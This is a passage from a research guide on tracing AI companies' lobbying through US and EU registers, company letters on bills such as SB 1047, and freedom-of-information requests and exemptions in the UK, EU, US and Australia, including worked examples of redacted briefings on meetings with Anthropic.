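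Combined figures like this one are hard to compare across sources. POGO's reported increase of 22% to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies and months add up to $4.42 million. Comparing POGO's third-quarter figure with Issue One's second-quarter figure would show a rise of 70% instead of 22%.

Outside lobbying firms may explain the gap. They file their own reports, and anyone who adds their income to the client's total counts the same money twice. This mistake would be easy to make with Anthropic, too. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives the company's spending in the last quarter of 2025 as $1.1 million, while the company's own report gives $840,000. The Examiner's running total also includes $210,000 from 2023,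 although Issue One says Anthropic began lobbying in March 2024. That would make sense if the newspaper had included outside firms.

Corporate groups and corrected filings cause similar problems. For the second quarter, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, which owns other businesses that lobby. LegiList shows two reports from Anthropic for the second quarter of 2025, an original for $910,000 and an amended version for $920,000, and only the amended one should count. Even careful analyses can contain errors. The subheading of Issue One's article dates a $41.8 million industry total to April to June, but the text dates it to January to June. The text is correct, because only a six-month period produces the $230,000 a day in the headline.

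Rounding matters less than any of this, at least for large companies. US filers round to the nearest $10,000, so Anthropic's $1.97 million could be off by $5,000 either way. The error is serious for a small contract, because a firm that reports $10,000 may have received anything from $5,000 to almost $15,000. ProPublica, a news organisation with its own lobbying database, warns that some filers include spending that doesn't belong in the report, such as state lobbying or other legal work.

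The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose 34%, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl. The increase is approximate because the register records spending in bands. A company in the €200,000–€299,999 band could increase its spending by almost half without changing its entry, while another could move up a band by spending a few euros more. The total also grows when a company registers for the first time, even if it was already lobbying. And because companies report their last full financial year, much of the spending in the 2025 figure is from 2024.

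The biggest limit of both the American and the European figures is that they cover all issues. The €151 million includes lobbying on competition, privacy and online content as well as AI. Meta's American total is three times Anthropic's, but it also covers child safety, privacy, energy and other subjects, so the ratio for AI rules alone could be different. The Chamber of Commerce is an extreme case, with a single total for lobbying on drones, bank capital, drug prices, childcare and many other subjects.

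Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbying filings don't divide payments by subject, so any such total depends on how the analyst counts contracts that cover both AI and other subjects. Counting the whole contract shows only the most that clients could have paid for AI lobbying.

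### Filings that turn out to be noise

Anyone can download filings from the US register in bulk, search them for a few keywords and chart the results. Hillier, who works at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, tried this in *Feeling the Elephant*, sorting filings from the current Congress by AI policy issue and type of organisation. The results were mixed, mainly because filers bundle unrelated issues together.

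One example is a report for the last quarter of 2024 by West Front Strategies, a lobbying firm that Microsoft paid $60,000. Hillier's chart put the report under "Safety and Risk", but the relevant entry combines AI with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post. It doesn't show which topics the three lobbyists spent their time on. The automated search also missed two other parts of the report, on competition policy and patents. Both probably matter to an AI company, but including every filing that mentions competition would have added too many filings to the chart.

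The search worked worst for preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws, and nearly all the filings it found were irrelevant. Preemption is an old issue in banking, and Hillier found that most filings from before mid-2025, when preemption became a major issue in AI policy, came from financial institutions. A researcher could remove many of these by requiring "preemption" and "artificial intelligence" to appear in the same entry, although bundling would still let some through.

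"Safety" is also ambiguous, because technology companies use it for both protecting children online and preventing dangerous behaviour by AI systems. In Anthropic's second-quarter report, the word appears only in the name of a package of bills on children's online safety. The report also has a line about AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which Axios reasonably described as lobbying on "AI safety standards". Someone searching for the keyword "safety" would have classified the report as child protection lobbying and missed the rest.

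Bill names can mislead too. The GUARD Act in Anthropic's report is S.3062, on AI, while the Chamber of Commerce's report includes a different GUARD Act, H.R. 8389, on financial data. Searching by bill number avoids this confusion, and reading a random sample of the matches shows how many are still irrelevant. Hillier doesn't give an error rate, so the chart is better evidence of the method's problems than of who lobbied most. Counts from the same search don't adequately support the conclusion that big technology companies dominate the flow of information to Congress, though it may well be correct.

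### Finding out which side a company took

The federal register records the subject and amount of lobbying but not whether the company wanted a bill to pass, so even a perfectly sorted set of filings would usually lack the most important fact. For example, one filing in ProPublica's database lists its subject as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", which either a supporter or an opponent of strict safety rules could have written.

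This makes industry totals easy to misread. The $7.5 million in POGO's article includes money from Anthropic, which publicly endorsed California's SB 53 and has argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and from Nvidia, which has argued against tighter limits. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The article also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was talking about political donations as well as lobbying, but the register doesn't support his claim for lobbying.

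A few American states, including Colorado and Massachusetts, ask lobbyists whether they support or oppose each bill. Elsewhere, a researcher has to find the company's position in letters to legislators, testimony and public statements. In California, the quickest place to start is the committee staff's analysis of each bill, because it lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition.

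California's SB 1047 is an example of what letters add to lobbying reports. The 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, to oppose it. Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle the issue. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision of the bill. The same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A lobbying report would list either company's work simply as "SB 1047", without its position or reasons.

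Anthropic lobbied to weaken the bill and then helped its chances of becoming law. In July, it offered to back the bill only if legislators changed it, for example by removing the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had occurred. Legislators made several of the changes it wanted, and Amodei's favourable letter followed in August. A researcher who found only the August letter would miss the earlier lobbying, so it helps to collect every letter and read them in date order beside the bill's amendments.

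Public letters can also give an incomplete picture of a company's position. A company can leave the opposition to a trade association, as members of TechNet could when it opposed SB 1047. It can also praise a bill in public and ask for something different in private. Issue One alleges that Meta worked privately to add legal immunity for technology companies to the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. In the register, that would look the same as lobbying for the bill's original text. Checking such an allegation requires the proposed wording or the emails that went with it, but Congress is exempt from the federal FOI law. A researcher would have to rely on a leak or on the company having sent the same wording to a government agency.

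## Writing a request that gets documents

Diaries and registers rarely show what a company told officials, so finding out usually takes an FOI request. Public bodies can refuse requests that would take too much work, so the safest approach is to name a few events that definitely happened and ask for the papers that officials normally produce for them.

### The procedure

1. Check what is already public. Many public bodies publish a disclosure log, a list of the documents they have already released under FOI. Sites such as WhatDoTheyKnow in the UK, AsktheEU, Right to Know in Australia and MuckRock in the US publish other people's requests along with the replies, which also show what wording worked.

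2. Choose the body that holds the record. For a minister's meeting, this is normally the minister's department. Requests about the British prime minister's office go to the Cabinet Office. If several bodies might have the documents, the requester can write to each of them. For example, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to both a bureau of the US Commerce Department and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked which companies were involved in the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before their release.

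3. Name the meeting or decision. Copying the date, organisation and subject from the diary makes the papers easier to find and leaves little room for a dispute about which meeting the requester means.

4. Set start and end dates for emails and messages. Two weeks before a meeting to a month after it will usually cover the preparation and the follow-up.

5. List the types of document. These include the briefing that officials wrote beforehand, the agenda, the readout (an official's summary of what people said), papers from the company, emails and app messages. It is worth asking for attachments explicitly, because a lobby paper may be attached to a short and uninformative email.

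6. Plan follow-up requests. The first release may mention other meetings, officials or documents that the requester can then ask for by name. In the UK, the cost limit also applies to a linked series of requests from one person or group, according to the ICO's *Charging a fee and cost limits*. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's FOI regulator.) A public body can add up the cost of similar requests that arrive within 60 working days, so splitting a large request into several small ones doesn't avoid the limit. The most important documents should therefore come first.

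### The rules in four jurisdictions

The table covers the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, the EU's Regulation 1049/2001, the US Freedom of Information Act and Australia's Freedom of Information Act 1982. American and Australian states have their own laws. For example, a request to a California agency about SB 53 falls under the California Public Records Act.

| Law | Who may ask | Deadline | Fees and cost ceiling | Outside the law |
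|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Anyone in the world, using their real name | 20 working days, normally with up to 20 more for a public interest test | Usually free; bodies can refuse if the work would cost over £600 (central government) or £450 (most others) | Individual MPs, political parties, intelligence agencies |
| EU | EU citizens, residents and organisations; institutions may accept others | 15 working days from registration, with 15 more in exceptional cases | Free for electronic copies; no fixed ceiling | Most papers of individual members of the European Parliament and their political groups |
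| US (federal) | Anyone | 20 working days, with 10 more in unusual circumstances | Depends on the requester; no fixed ceiling | Congress, the courts, the president's closest advisers |
| Australia (federal) | Anyone, even anonymously | 30 calendar days, with extensions for consulting third parties and other reasons | No application fee, but possible hourly charges; agencies can refuse work that would unreasonably divert their resources | MPs who are not ministers, intelligence agencies |

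Researchers can use FOI requests to get records about some people whom the diaries don't cover. British special advisers are civil servants, so the FOI act covers their official papers. A researcher could ask the Cabinet Office for the papers from Varun Chandra's meetings with technology companies. In the US, the Office of Science and Technology Policy accepts FOI requests even though it is part of the White House. A federal agency may also hold emails it exchanged with one of the president's exempt advisers.

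US public records fees depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay for searching, review and copying, while journalists pay only for copying. Agencies should waive fees if disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and isn't mainly in the requester's commercial interest. Protect Democracy asked for a waiver and for the journalists' rate, and also agreed to pay up to $100 if the agency refused the waiver, which kept a small bill from delaying the request.

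### A request built from the diary

On 8 April 2025, someone sent DSIT request FOI2025-00300. The requester listed five meetings from Peter Kyle's published diary: Amazon and Meta on 9 July 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 16 July, the AI regulation roundtable on 14 August and Microsoft on 10 September. The requester asked for "briefings, readouts and other memoranda related to these meetings".

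DSIT replied on 5 June with a partial disclosure. It identified eight documents: briefings for all five meetings and readouts for three of them (Microsoft, the CMA and Meta). DSIT had already released the Amazon readout in response to an earlier request, so it provided a link. The requester could have found that readout in the disclosure log on the first day. DSIT also withheld some material under other exemptions, including those for policy development and commercial interests.

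The reply took 38 working days, and the 20-working-day limit expired on 9 May. According to the ICO's *Time limits for compliance under the Freedom of Information Act (Section 10)*, a public body can extend the limit only if it needs more time for a public interest test. It must tell the requester in writing within the first 20 working days, name the exemption and estimate when it will decide. The total should not normally exceed 40 working days.

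DSIT could have qualified for an extension, since four of the exemptions it cited require a public interest test. But its published response doesn't mention an extension. If DSIT never sent the requester notice of one, the reply was 18 working days late. If it did, 38 working days was within the normal maximum, but the department still had to release anything that didn't depend on the test, such as the link to the Amazon readout, by 9 May.

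A requester could also follow up on two gaps in the release. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300* page has all but one of the eight documents, the Amazon briefing, which DSIT may have withheld in full or forgotten to upload. The department also didn't list a readout of the August roundtable, so the requester could send a short second request asking whether anyone took notes.

The request worked because it named real meetings and two types of document that officials routinely write. But "other memoranda" is vague, and the request could also have asked for agendas, papers from the companies and emails sent afterwards. Company papers would have been especially useful, because a readout contains only what an official chose to write down.

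### Rewriting a request that is too broad

A request to DSIT for "all correspondence on AI" would probably exceed the £600 limit, and the department could refuse it based on an estimate of the cost. At the fixed rate of £25 an hour, the limit allows 24 hours for checking whether the department has the information, then finding, retrieving and extracting it. An official who checked one email a minute would get through 1,440 in that time, and a search of DSIT's mailboxes for "AI" would probably find many times more.

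DSIT refused a real request of this kind in April 2025. The requester wanted any records of UK ministers' interactions with ChatGPT or similar systems, plus related policies, emails and briefings. DSIT replied that even finding out whether it had the information would take more than 24 hours. It advised the requester to name the chatbots, choose one minister and give a date range. (The page gives 10 May as the date of the response but 10 April as the date of publication, so anyone calculating response times from a disclosure log should check for errors like this.)

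A better version of "all correspondence on AI" would start from a specific question. One good candidate is what the DSIT official Emran Mian told AI companies on the day of the 2024 King's Speech. The request could read:

> Please provide the following documents about Emran Mian's meetings on 17 July 2024 with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which appear in the department's published list of senior officials' meetings:
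>
> 1. any briefing or agenda;
> 2. any minutes, readout or notes;
> 3. any papers or slides from the companies;
> 4. emails and messages about these meetings, including attachments, sent between Mian's office and the companies from 3 July to 16 August 2024.
>
> If this would exceed the cost limit, please provide items 1 to 3 for OpenAI and Anthropic only.

This request limits the search to one official's office, five companies and about six weeks. The last sentence is a fallback that lets the department release something if the full request is too expensive. Someone similarly asked DSIT for all its ministers' ChatGPT prompts, or just the secretary of state's if the full set would cost too much.

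The rewritten request could still produce very little. If the "meetings" were short phone calls, officials may not have taken notes. A reply that the department has no notes would be worth reporting, because it would show that nobody kept a record of what DSIT told the companies that day.

A request under the £600 limit can still be refused, because the limit doesn't count the time officials spend deciding which passages to black out. If that work would be grossly oppressive, a public body can consider refusing the request as vexatious, according to the ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)*. A narrower request after a refusal counts as a new request with its own 20-day deadline, so an overly broad first attempt can easily add a month to the wait.

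### Asking the European Commission

The same method works in Brussels. In May 2025, Hoedeman, of Corporate Europe Observatory, used AsktheEU to request documents about 17 meetings between technology companies or their lobby groups and the advisers of Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumers. The request listed the organisation, date and subject of each meeting. Three of the meetings, with IBM, Microsoft and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had subjects that mentioned AI.

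The request listed six types of document: agendas, minutes, meeting papers, emails sent beforehand, follow-up papers and follow-up emails. It included attachments and excluded the summary minutes the Commission had already published. This list is better than the one in FOI2025-00300 because it covers what the companies sent as well as what officials wrote. The Commission released 19 files after missing several deadlines over about six months.

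A shorter request can also work. Fanta (2026), of the news organisation Follow the Money, asked for documents from four meetings that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and his advisers had with Meta, Amazon and Apple. Fanta noted that the minutes were already online and asked for everything else, such as emails arranging the meetings. The Commission released ten documents. Their titles show that the meetings with Meta in September 2025 and Amazon in Davos were "cancelled at Commissioner level". There are minutes for the Meta meeting, so Šefčovič's staff probably held it without him. Someone who counted meetings without reading the documents could have wrongly assumed that Šefčovič attended both.

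The EU has no equivalent of the £600 limit, but the Commission can ask a requester to narrow a request as part of a "fair solution". In December 2025, Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission's AI Office for documents about the drafting of the Code of Practice, including lists of participants and their written submissions. In February, the Commission proposed a limit of 15 documents, according to the correspondence on AsktheEU. Carvalho replied that this number had no specific basis in EU law and that other requesters had received far more. The revised request still covered up to 998 feedback forms on the drafts, although Carvalho offered to narrow most of these to the chapter on safety and security.

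Officials would have to check each form before releasing it, but 15 forms would be too few to show what industry as a whole wanted from the code. The Commission later sent several batches of files. A researcher in this position should rank the documents in advance, for example by putting the largest AI companies' submissions first, so that a compromise keeps the most important ones.

### What counts as a record

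FOI laws cover recorded information in almost any form. Protect Democracy's request, for example, included text messages, voicemails and work-related emails in personal accounts. One British test of this involved Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT.

Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025, New Scientist asked DSIT for his full ChatGPT history in OpenAI's data export format. DSIT refused on cost grounds. The export included a technical data file, and the department said it would take more than 24 hours to convert it into readable text and separate Kyle's official use from his personal use. FOI law applied only to the official part, because the department did not "hold" the rest.

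DSIT then suggested asking for a plain-text copy of the prompts and responses that Kyle made as secretary of state, which it could provide from a more readable file in the same export. New Scientist sent a request with that wording on the day of the refusal and got the records on 11 March, according to DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025). Both replies arrived on the 20th working day, the last day allowed. A different first request might have got the records in four weeks instead of eight.

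City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported that the records show Kyle asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts to appear on and what "quantum" meant. The records are poor evidence of industry influence because, although OpenAI made ChatGPT, nothing in these prompts suggests that its answers changed a policy. The release matters more because it shows that a minister's chatbot conversations can be official records, even in an account that the department doesn't control.

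The ICO has since confirmed the general rule in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If staff use an AI tool for work and it keeps their conversations, both the prompts and the outputs fall under FOI law, and the public body must search the tool when a request covers them. But the law doesn't require public bodies to recreate anything they never saved. According to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025), departments told New Scientist that they kept no record of prompts to Redbox, a chatbot that thousands of civil servants used. A researcher can first ask for a department's rules on keeping such records to find out whether they exist.

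### Requests drafted with AI

Many requesters now use AI to write their requests. The ICO announced guidance on these requests in May, in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), and the current version is from October. The guidance confirms that a request written with AI can be valid even if it misquotes the law. But FOI officers told the ICO that such requests are often long, repetitive and broader than they need to be. Some cite ICO decisions or court cases that don't exist.

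Asking for too much is the biggest problem for the requester, since a public body can refuse a broad request on cost grounds. The ICO recommends checking that the final text asks only for what the person wants, is short and clear, has no obvious factual errors and is polite. AI is probably more useful for finding meetings in a diary or summarising earlier releases than for adding legal arguments to a request. Public bodies can refuse AI-written requests that repeat earlier ones or aim only to disrupt their work.

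The ICO also suggests that AI may explain the recent increase in requests. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that UK government bodies covered by the official statistics received 94,526 requests in 2025, up 14% from 83,041 in 2024. But these totals don't show how many people used AI, or how many would have sent a request without it.

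In September 2025, the Australian government introduced a bill to allow application fees, ban anonymous requests and let agencies refuse any request that would take more than 40 hours. Health minister Mark Butler said of the anonymous requests that "many of them we're sure are AI bot-generated", according to Startup Daily's *Why Albanese government claims that AI is behind a surge in FOI* (2025). Attorney-general Michelle Rowland warned parliament about offshore actors using AI to request government information anonymously.

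The ministers' main example was eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, where requests rose by 2,288% in a year. eSafety said that many of them came from a campaign to divert its resources, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*, part of a Senate committee's report on the bill. But Startup Daily found that eSafety had acknowledged, in documents in its disclosure log, that the requests came from multiple real people. They had used an online form from the Free Speech Union of Australia, whose co-founder said that the form contained no AI.

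Other agencies couldn't support the claim either. The federal police had detected no AI-generated requests, and officials from Home Affairs and Services Australia gave a Senate inquiry no evidence of any, according to The Nightly's *AFP finds no evidence of AI bots exploiting FOI system*. The Attorney-General's Department, which was responsible for the bill, could not show that bots were making requests when senators asked in October (Region, 2025).

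FOI requests helped to test these claims about FOI. One requester asked the department for a single 2025 document containing evidence of bots making requests at scale, and offered to accept just the relevant sentences. The request was partly successful, according to Right to Know's *Evidence related to AI bots making FOI requests*. Another request produced the Attorney-General's Department's *Talking Points* (2025), from four days before the government introduced the bill. They contain the best evidence for the ministers' side, which is that at one unnamed agency, almost 20% of open requests for personal information and 50% of the others included AI-generated content.

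That statistic supports a weaker claim than the one ministers made. A person who asks a chatbot to improve a request is not a bot, as Senator David Shoebridge also pointed out at the October hearing. The talking points don't explain how the agency recognised AI-generated text, which is hard to do reliably. This also weakens the police's evidence, because officers could have received AI-written requests without noticing. The talking points also cite AI tools that supposedly flooded American election workers with requests in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. One article the department circulated as support has a headline saying only that chatbots "could make it worse".

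The government withdrew the bill in March 2026 because it lacked support in the Senate, according to OpenAustralia (2026). The government remains committed to reform, but for now people can send federal FOI requests anonymously and without an application fee, and there is no 40-hour cap.

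## What governments withhold and on what grounds

Even a well-written request can produce pages that are mostly redacted. Public bodies can withhold text only if an exemption covers it, and they normally have to name the exemption. A reader who knows the main exemptions can often work out what kind of material is missing and whether the refusal is worth challenging.

Some exemptions apply only if release would do harm, while others cover a whole class of documents. Some also require a public interest test, so the public body has to release the text if the case for disclosure is strong enough. An asterisk in the table marks these exemptions.

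| Purpose | UK | EU | US (federal) | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deliberation | Sections 35* and 36* | Article 4(3)* | Exemption 5 | Sections 47C* and 47E(d)* |
| Commercial confidence | Section 43*; section 41 | Article 4(2)* | Exemption 4 | Section 47G*; sections 45 and 47 |
| Personal data | Section 40 | Article 4(1)(b) | Exemption 6, which has its own balancing test | Section 47F* |
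| Foreign relations and security | Sections 24* and 27*; section 23 | Article 4(1)(a) | Exemption 1 | Section 33 |
| Cabinet papers | Sections 35* and 36* | No separate exemption | No separate exemption | Section 34 |

All four laws also require a body to release the rest of a document if it can reasonably separate it from the exempt part.

### Internal deliberation

Governments argue that officials give less honest advice if they expect it to become public. In the UK, section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act covers anything that relates to making government policy. The department doesn't have to show harm to use it, although harm matters in the public interest test. Section 36 covers other information whose release would inhibit frank advice or discussion. It depends on the "reasonable opinion of a qualified person", who in a government department is a minister, so a minister can supply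 the opinion that keeps a colleague's meeting papers secret.

Australia's section 47C exemption covers opinions, advice and recommendations but not purely factual material. Section 47E(d) covers information whose release would substantially harm an agency's operations. The EU's wording is stricter, since it applies only when release would "seriously undermine" the institution's decision-making.

Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. In policy work, these are usually documents that officials wrote to inform a pending decision. Since 2016, agencies can withhold them only if they also foresee actual harm from release.

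Exemption 5 rarely covers what a company sends to an agency. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* that papers in which Native American tribes argued for their own share of river water were not internal. The same reasoning should apply when an AI company asks for a lighter rule. An official's notes of a meeting with the company are internal, but the agency normally has to release the facts in them.

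British departments sometimes treat companies as part of the internal discussion. In *Tech Industry meetings* (2025), its reply to the request about five of Peter Kyle's meetings, DSIT argued that officials and "external third-party companies" needed a "safe space" to develop their thinking together. It also argued that the public might misinterpret unfinished discussions. An Australian agency couldn't use the second argument, because Australia's FOI act bars agencies from considering possible misunderstanding or embarrassment to the government in the public interest test.

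### Commercial confidence

In the UK, section 43 lets public authorities withhold trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Section 41 exempts information that a company gave in confidence, if the company could successfully sue over its release. The EU's Article 4(2) also protects commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

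Australian departments have three provisions to choose from. Section 47 covers trade secrets and information that would lose commercial value if released. Section 47G covers other business information whose release would unreasonably harm a company or discourage people from giving the government information in future. Section 45 covers material obtained in confidence. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the requirements of section 45 in its *Notice of Decision* on an unrelated request in December 2025: the information must be specific, confidential in nature, and understood by both sides to be confidential, and its unauthorised release would have to cause detriment. Departments must weigh the public interest when they rely on section 47G, but not when they rely on section 45 or 47.

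Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. Until 2019, an agency that wanted to withhold information a company had been required to provide usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store earned from food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

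The ruling makes it easier for AI companies to protect information such as unpublished test results. It should matter less for lobbying letters, because the protected information still has to be commercial or financial. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that information isn't commercial just because its release could hurt a business. A company that has made the same argument in public as in its letter would also struggle to show that it keeps the argument private.

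### Personal data

In the UK, section 40 lets departments withhold a name if releasing it would break data protection law. Departments usually release the names of senior officials and redact those of junior ones. In Australia, section 47F exempts personal information if disclosing it would be "unreasonable", which depends partly on whether the person is already publicly connected with the subject. In the US, Exemption 6 covers files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy.

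The EU is stricter about names. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Bavarian Lager* case that the Commission could withhold the names of five people who had attended a meeting with beer industry representatives, because the requester hadn't shown why it needed them. Anyone requesting lobbyists' names from the Commission should therefore explain why they need them, for example to check whether a former official attended. Requesters who need only employers and job titles can avoid most of this dispute by asking only for those.

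### Foreign relations, security and cabinet papers

Section 27 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act covers harm to foreign relations, and section 24 covers national security. Section 23 covers anything that came from the intelligence agencies, whether or not disclosing it would cause harm. In the EU and Australia, the public body has to show that disclosure would be likely to harm security or foreign relations, but it doesn't have to weigh the public interest. US Exemption 1 applies only to information the government has properly classified.

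Departments use these exemptions for company meetings too. DSIT cited sections 23, 24 and 27 to withhold parts of the papers on Kyle's meetings. It warned of a "mosaic effect", in which an attacker pieces together harmless-looking details to find weaknesses in technology companies' systems. The ICO's *Department for Business and Trade* (2024) concerns a British minister's meetings with Infosys, an Indian technology company. The department first relied on confidence and commercial interests, then added personal data, and raised foreign relations only during the ICO's investigation. The ICO accepted the foreign relations argument, so a requester could have spent months rebutting the original grounds and still lost.

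Australia's section 34 covers documents that officials wrote mainly for cabinet, as well as records of cabinet's discussions. The government can withhold these without showing harm or applying a public interest test. But a company's letter doesn't become a cabinet document just because someone attaches it to a cabinet paper. British cabinet papers fall under sections 35 and 36, so a public interest test applies to them. The US has no cabinet exemption, but Exemption 5 also protects the president's confidential communications with close advisers.

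### Reading the gaps in an Australian briefing

Australian departments print section numbers over the text they remove. In April 2026, Australian ministers met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign a non-binding agreement on AI cooperation. The industry department released its briefing for the meeting three times, as FOI 300438 (*Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei*, 2026), as FOI 300479 (same title, 2026) and within FOI 300524 (*Anthropic AI MOU*, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released a fourth copy in its own *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026).

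The table compares the four copies. It matches section numbers to gaps by their order on the page, so a few matches could be wrong.

| Passage | Industry department's copies | Prime Minister's department's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Last item under "What they want" | Blank, s 47C | Blank, s 47C |
| Work with other AI companies | "The Government is also in [gap] and is open to…" | "The Government [gap] is open to…" |
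| Anthropic's interest in Australian data centres | Blank, probably s 45 | Shown |
| Text before a passage on copyright | Blank, s 45 | Blank, s 47G |
| Text after that passage | Blank, s 33 (security) and s 47G | Blank, s 33 (security and foreign relations) |
| "Sensitivities" | Blank, s 33 (foreign relations) | Blank, s 33 (foreign relations) |
| Officials' contact details | s 22 in FOI 300438, s 47F in FOI 300524 | s 22 |

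The Prime Minister's department released a sentence that the industry department removed from all three of its copies. The sentence reported that, as Anthropic looked beyond the US to democratic countries that share its values, "Australia is high on its list of places to build data centres". If the industry department relied on section 45, its claim looks weak, because three weeks before the meeting Anthropic had publicly announced that it was exploring more computing capacity in Australia and called this a "natural fit" with its belief that democracies should lead in AI. The removed sentence added only how highly Anthropic ranked Australia, which could have affected negotiations but is hardly a trade secret.

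Both departments removed the text before the copyright passage, but the industry department cited section 45 and the Prime Minister's department cited section 47G, so only the Prime Minister's department had to consider the public interest. The section number shows which legal argument an official chose, so it is only a rough guide to the content. For example, in one release the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) cited section 47E(d), on agency operations, instead of section 33 when it removed the Home Affairs department's national security points about the same meeting.

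Other documents help to fill some of the gaps. The words missing after "The Government is also in" probably describe talks with other AI companies, because a separate submission to the minister in FOI 300479 refers to "discussions with leading AI companies" about such agreements. The Prime Minister's department also released a February 2026 email in which an official mentions draft agreements "with [gap] Anthropic". The gap is probably another company's name.

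The missing text around the copyright passage is harder to reconstruct. In emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released in response to a request about copyright, an official tells Anthropic that the department would welcome a meeting on the subject. The missing text may describe Anthropic's position, but nothing in the four copies confirms this.

The industry department removed an item from "What they want" and left "What we want" intact. It did much the same in its brief for a meeting in February, *Meeting with Anthropic* (2026), which shows most of the government's aims but leaves the company's entirely blank. That is odd, because section 47C is supposed to protect the government's thinking. An official's guess about what a company wants could count as opinion, but a request the company made is a fact. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to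 Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* reports that other released briefing notes, for Amodei's meeting with the treasurer, give the company's reason for asking to meet, including "particularly copyright reform". So at least one department was willing to release this kind of information.

The "Sensitivities" section is blank in every copy, on foreign relations grounds. The Australian Treasury (2026) released a brief for the treasurer's meeting that openly describes Anthropic's legal dispute with the US government over military use of its AI. The missing section could be about the same dispute, but it could just as easily be about China.

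Section 22 lets a department delete material that is irrelevant to the request without claiming an exemption. Departments often use it to remove junior officials' names and phone numbers. The Treasury released emails with the full names and addresses of Anthropic staff who were arranging the visit, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) removed the names from similar emails. Checking several departments' releases can therefore help a researcher identify who represented a company.

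FOI 300479 skips page 5 of the brief, which lists the departments that officials consulted. A reader can spot the gap only from the page numbers. Security labels do not reliably show what is exempt. The February email about the draft agreements is labelled "Legal-Privilege", but the Prime Minister's department released much of it.

The three releases from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources answered different requests. According to the department's disclosure log, FOI 300438 was about events involving Anthropic in Canberra, FOI 300479 was about ministerial briefs on the company, and FOI 300524 was about Australia's AI Safety Institute. Someone who searched the log for "Anthropic" would miss the third. Releases on related subjects are worth opening because they may contain the same document with different parts withheld.

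### The same question to seven governments

Neus Vidal and Nasir Muftić spent over a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI. Vidal (2025) describes the responses of six ministries in five countries:

| Ministry | Response |
|---|---|
| UK Department for Business and Trade | Released redacted documents; cited personal data for officials' names, and companies' commercial interests |
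| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Refused because of cost |
| German Federal Chancellery | Cited the amount of work and possible fees |
| Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Released redacted documents; cited commercial interests and companies' expectation of confidentiality |
| Spanish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation | Refused to release minutes because they were "internal notes" |
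| Danish Ministry of Digital Government and Gender Equality | Confirmed the meetings but had no minutes |

Some documents were blank except for a couple of words. Vidal concludes that the public can't see how companies influence AI rules and that national governments are more secretive than the EU institutions, whose meetings are relatively accessible.

The responses show that a researcher can't rely on getting similar records from different countries. They are weaker evidence of deliberate secrecy. A refusal on cost grounds may just mean that the request was too broad, and both the British technology department and the German Chancellery objected to the amount of work. Nobody sent the same ministries a matching request about banks or farmers, so the test can't show that governments are especially protective of technology companies.

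Spain's response is more troubling. Its transparency law lets ministries reject requests for notes, drafts and other supporting material. That may make sense for an official's rough notes, but minutes are often the only record of what a company asked a ministry to do. If a ministry can call minutes internal notes, it can withhold what was said at almost any lobbying meeting.

### Amazon's £8 billion investment

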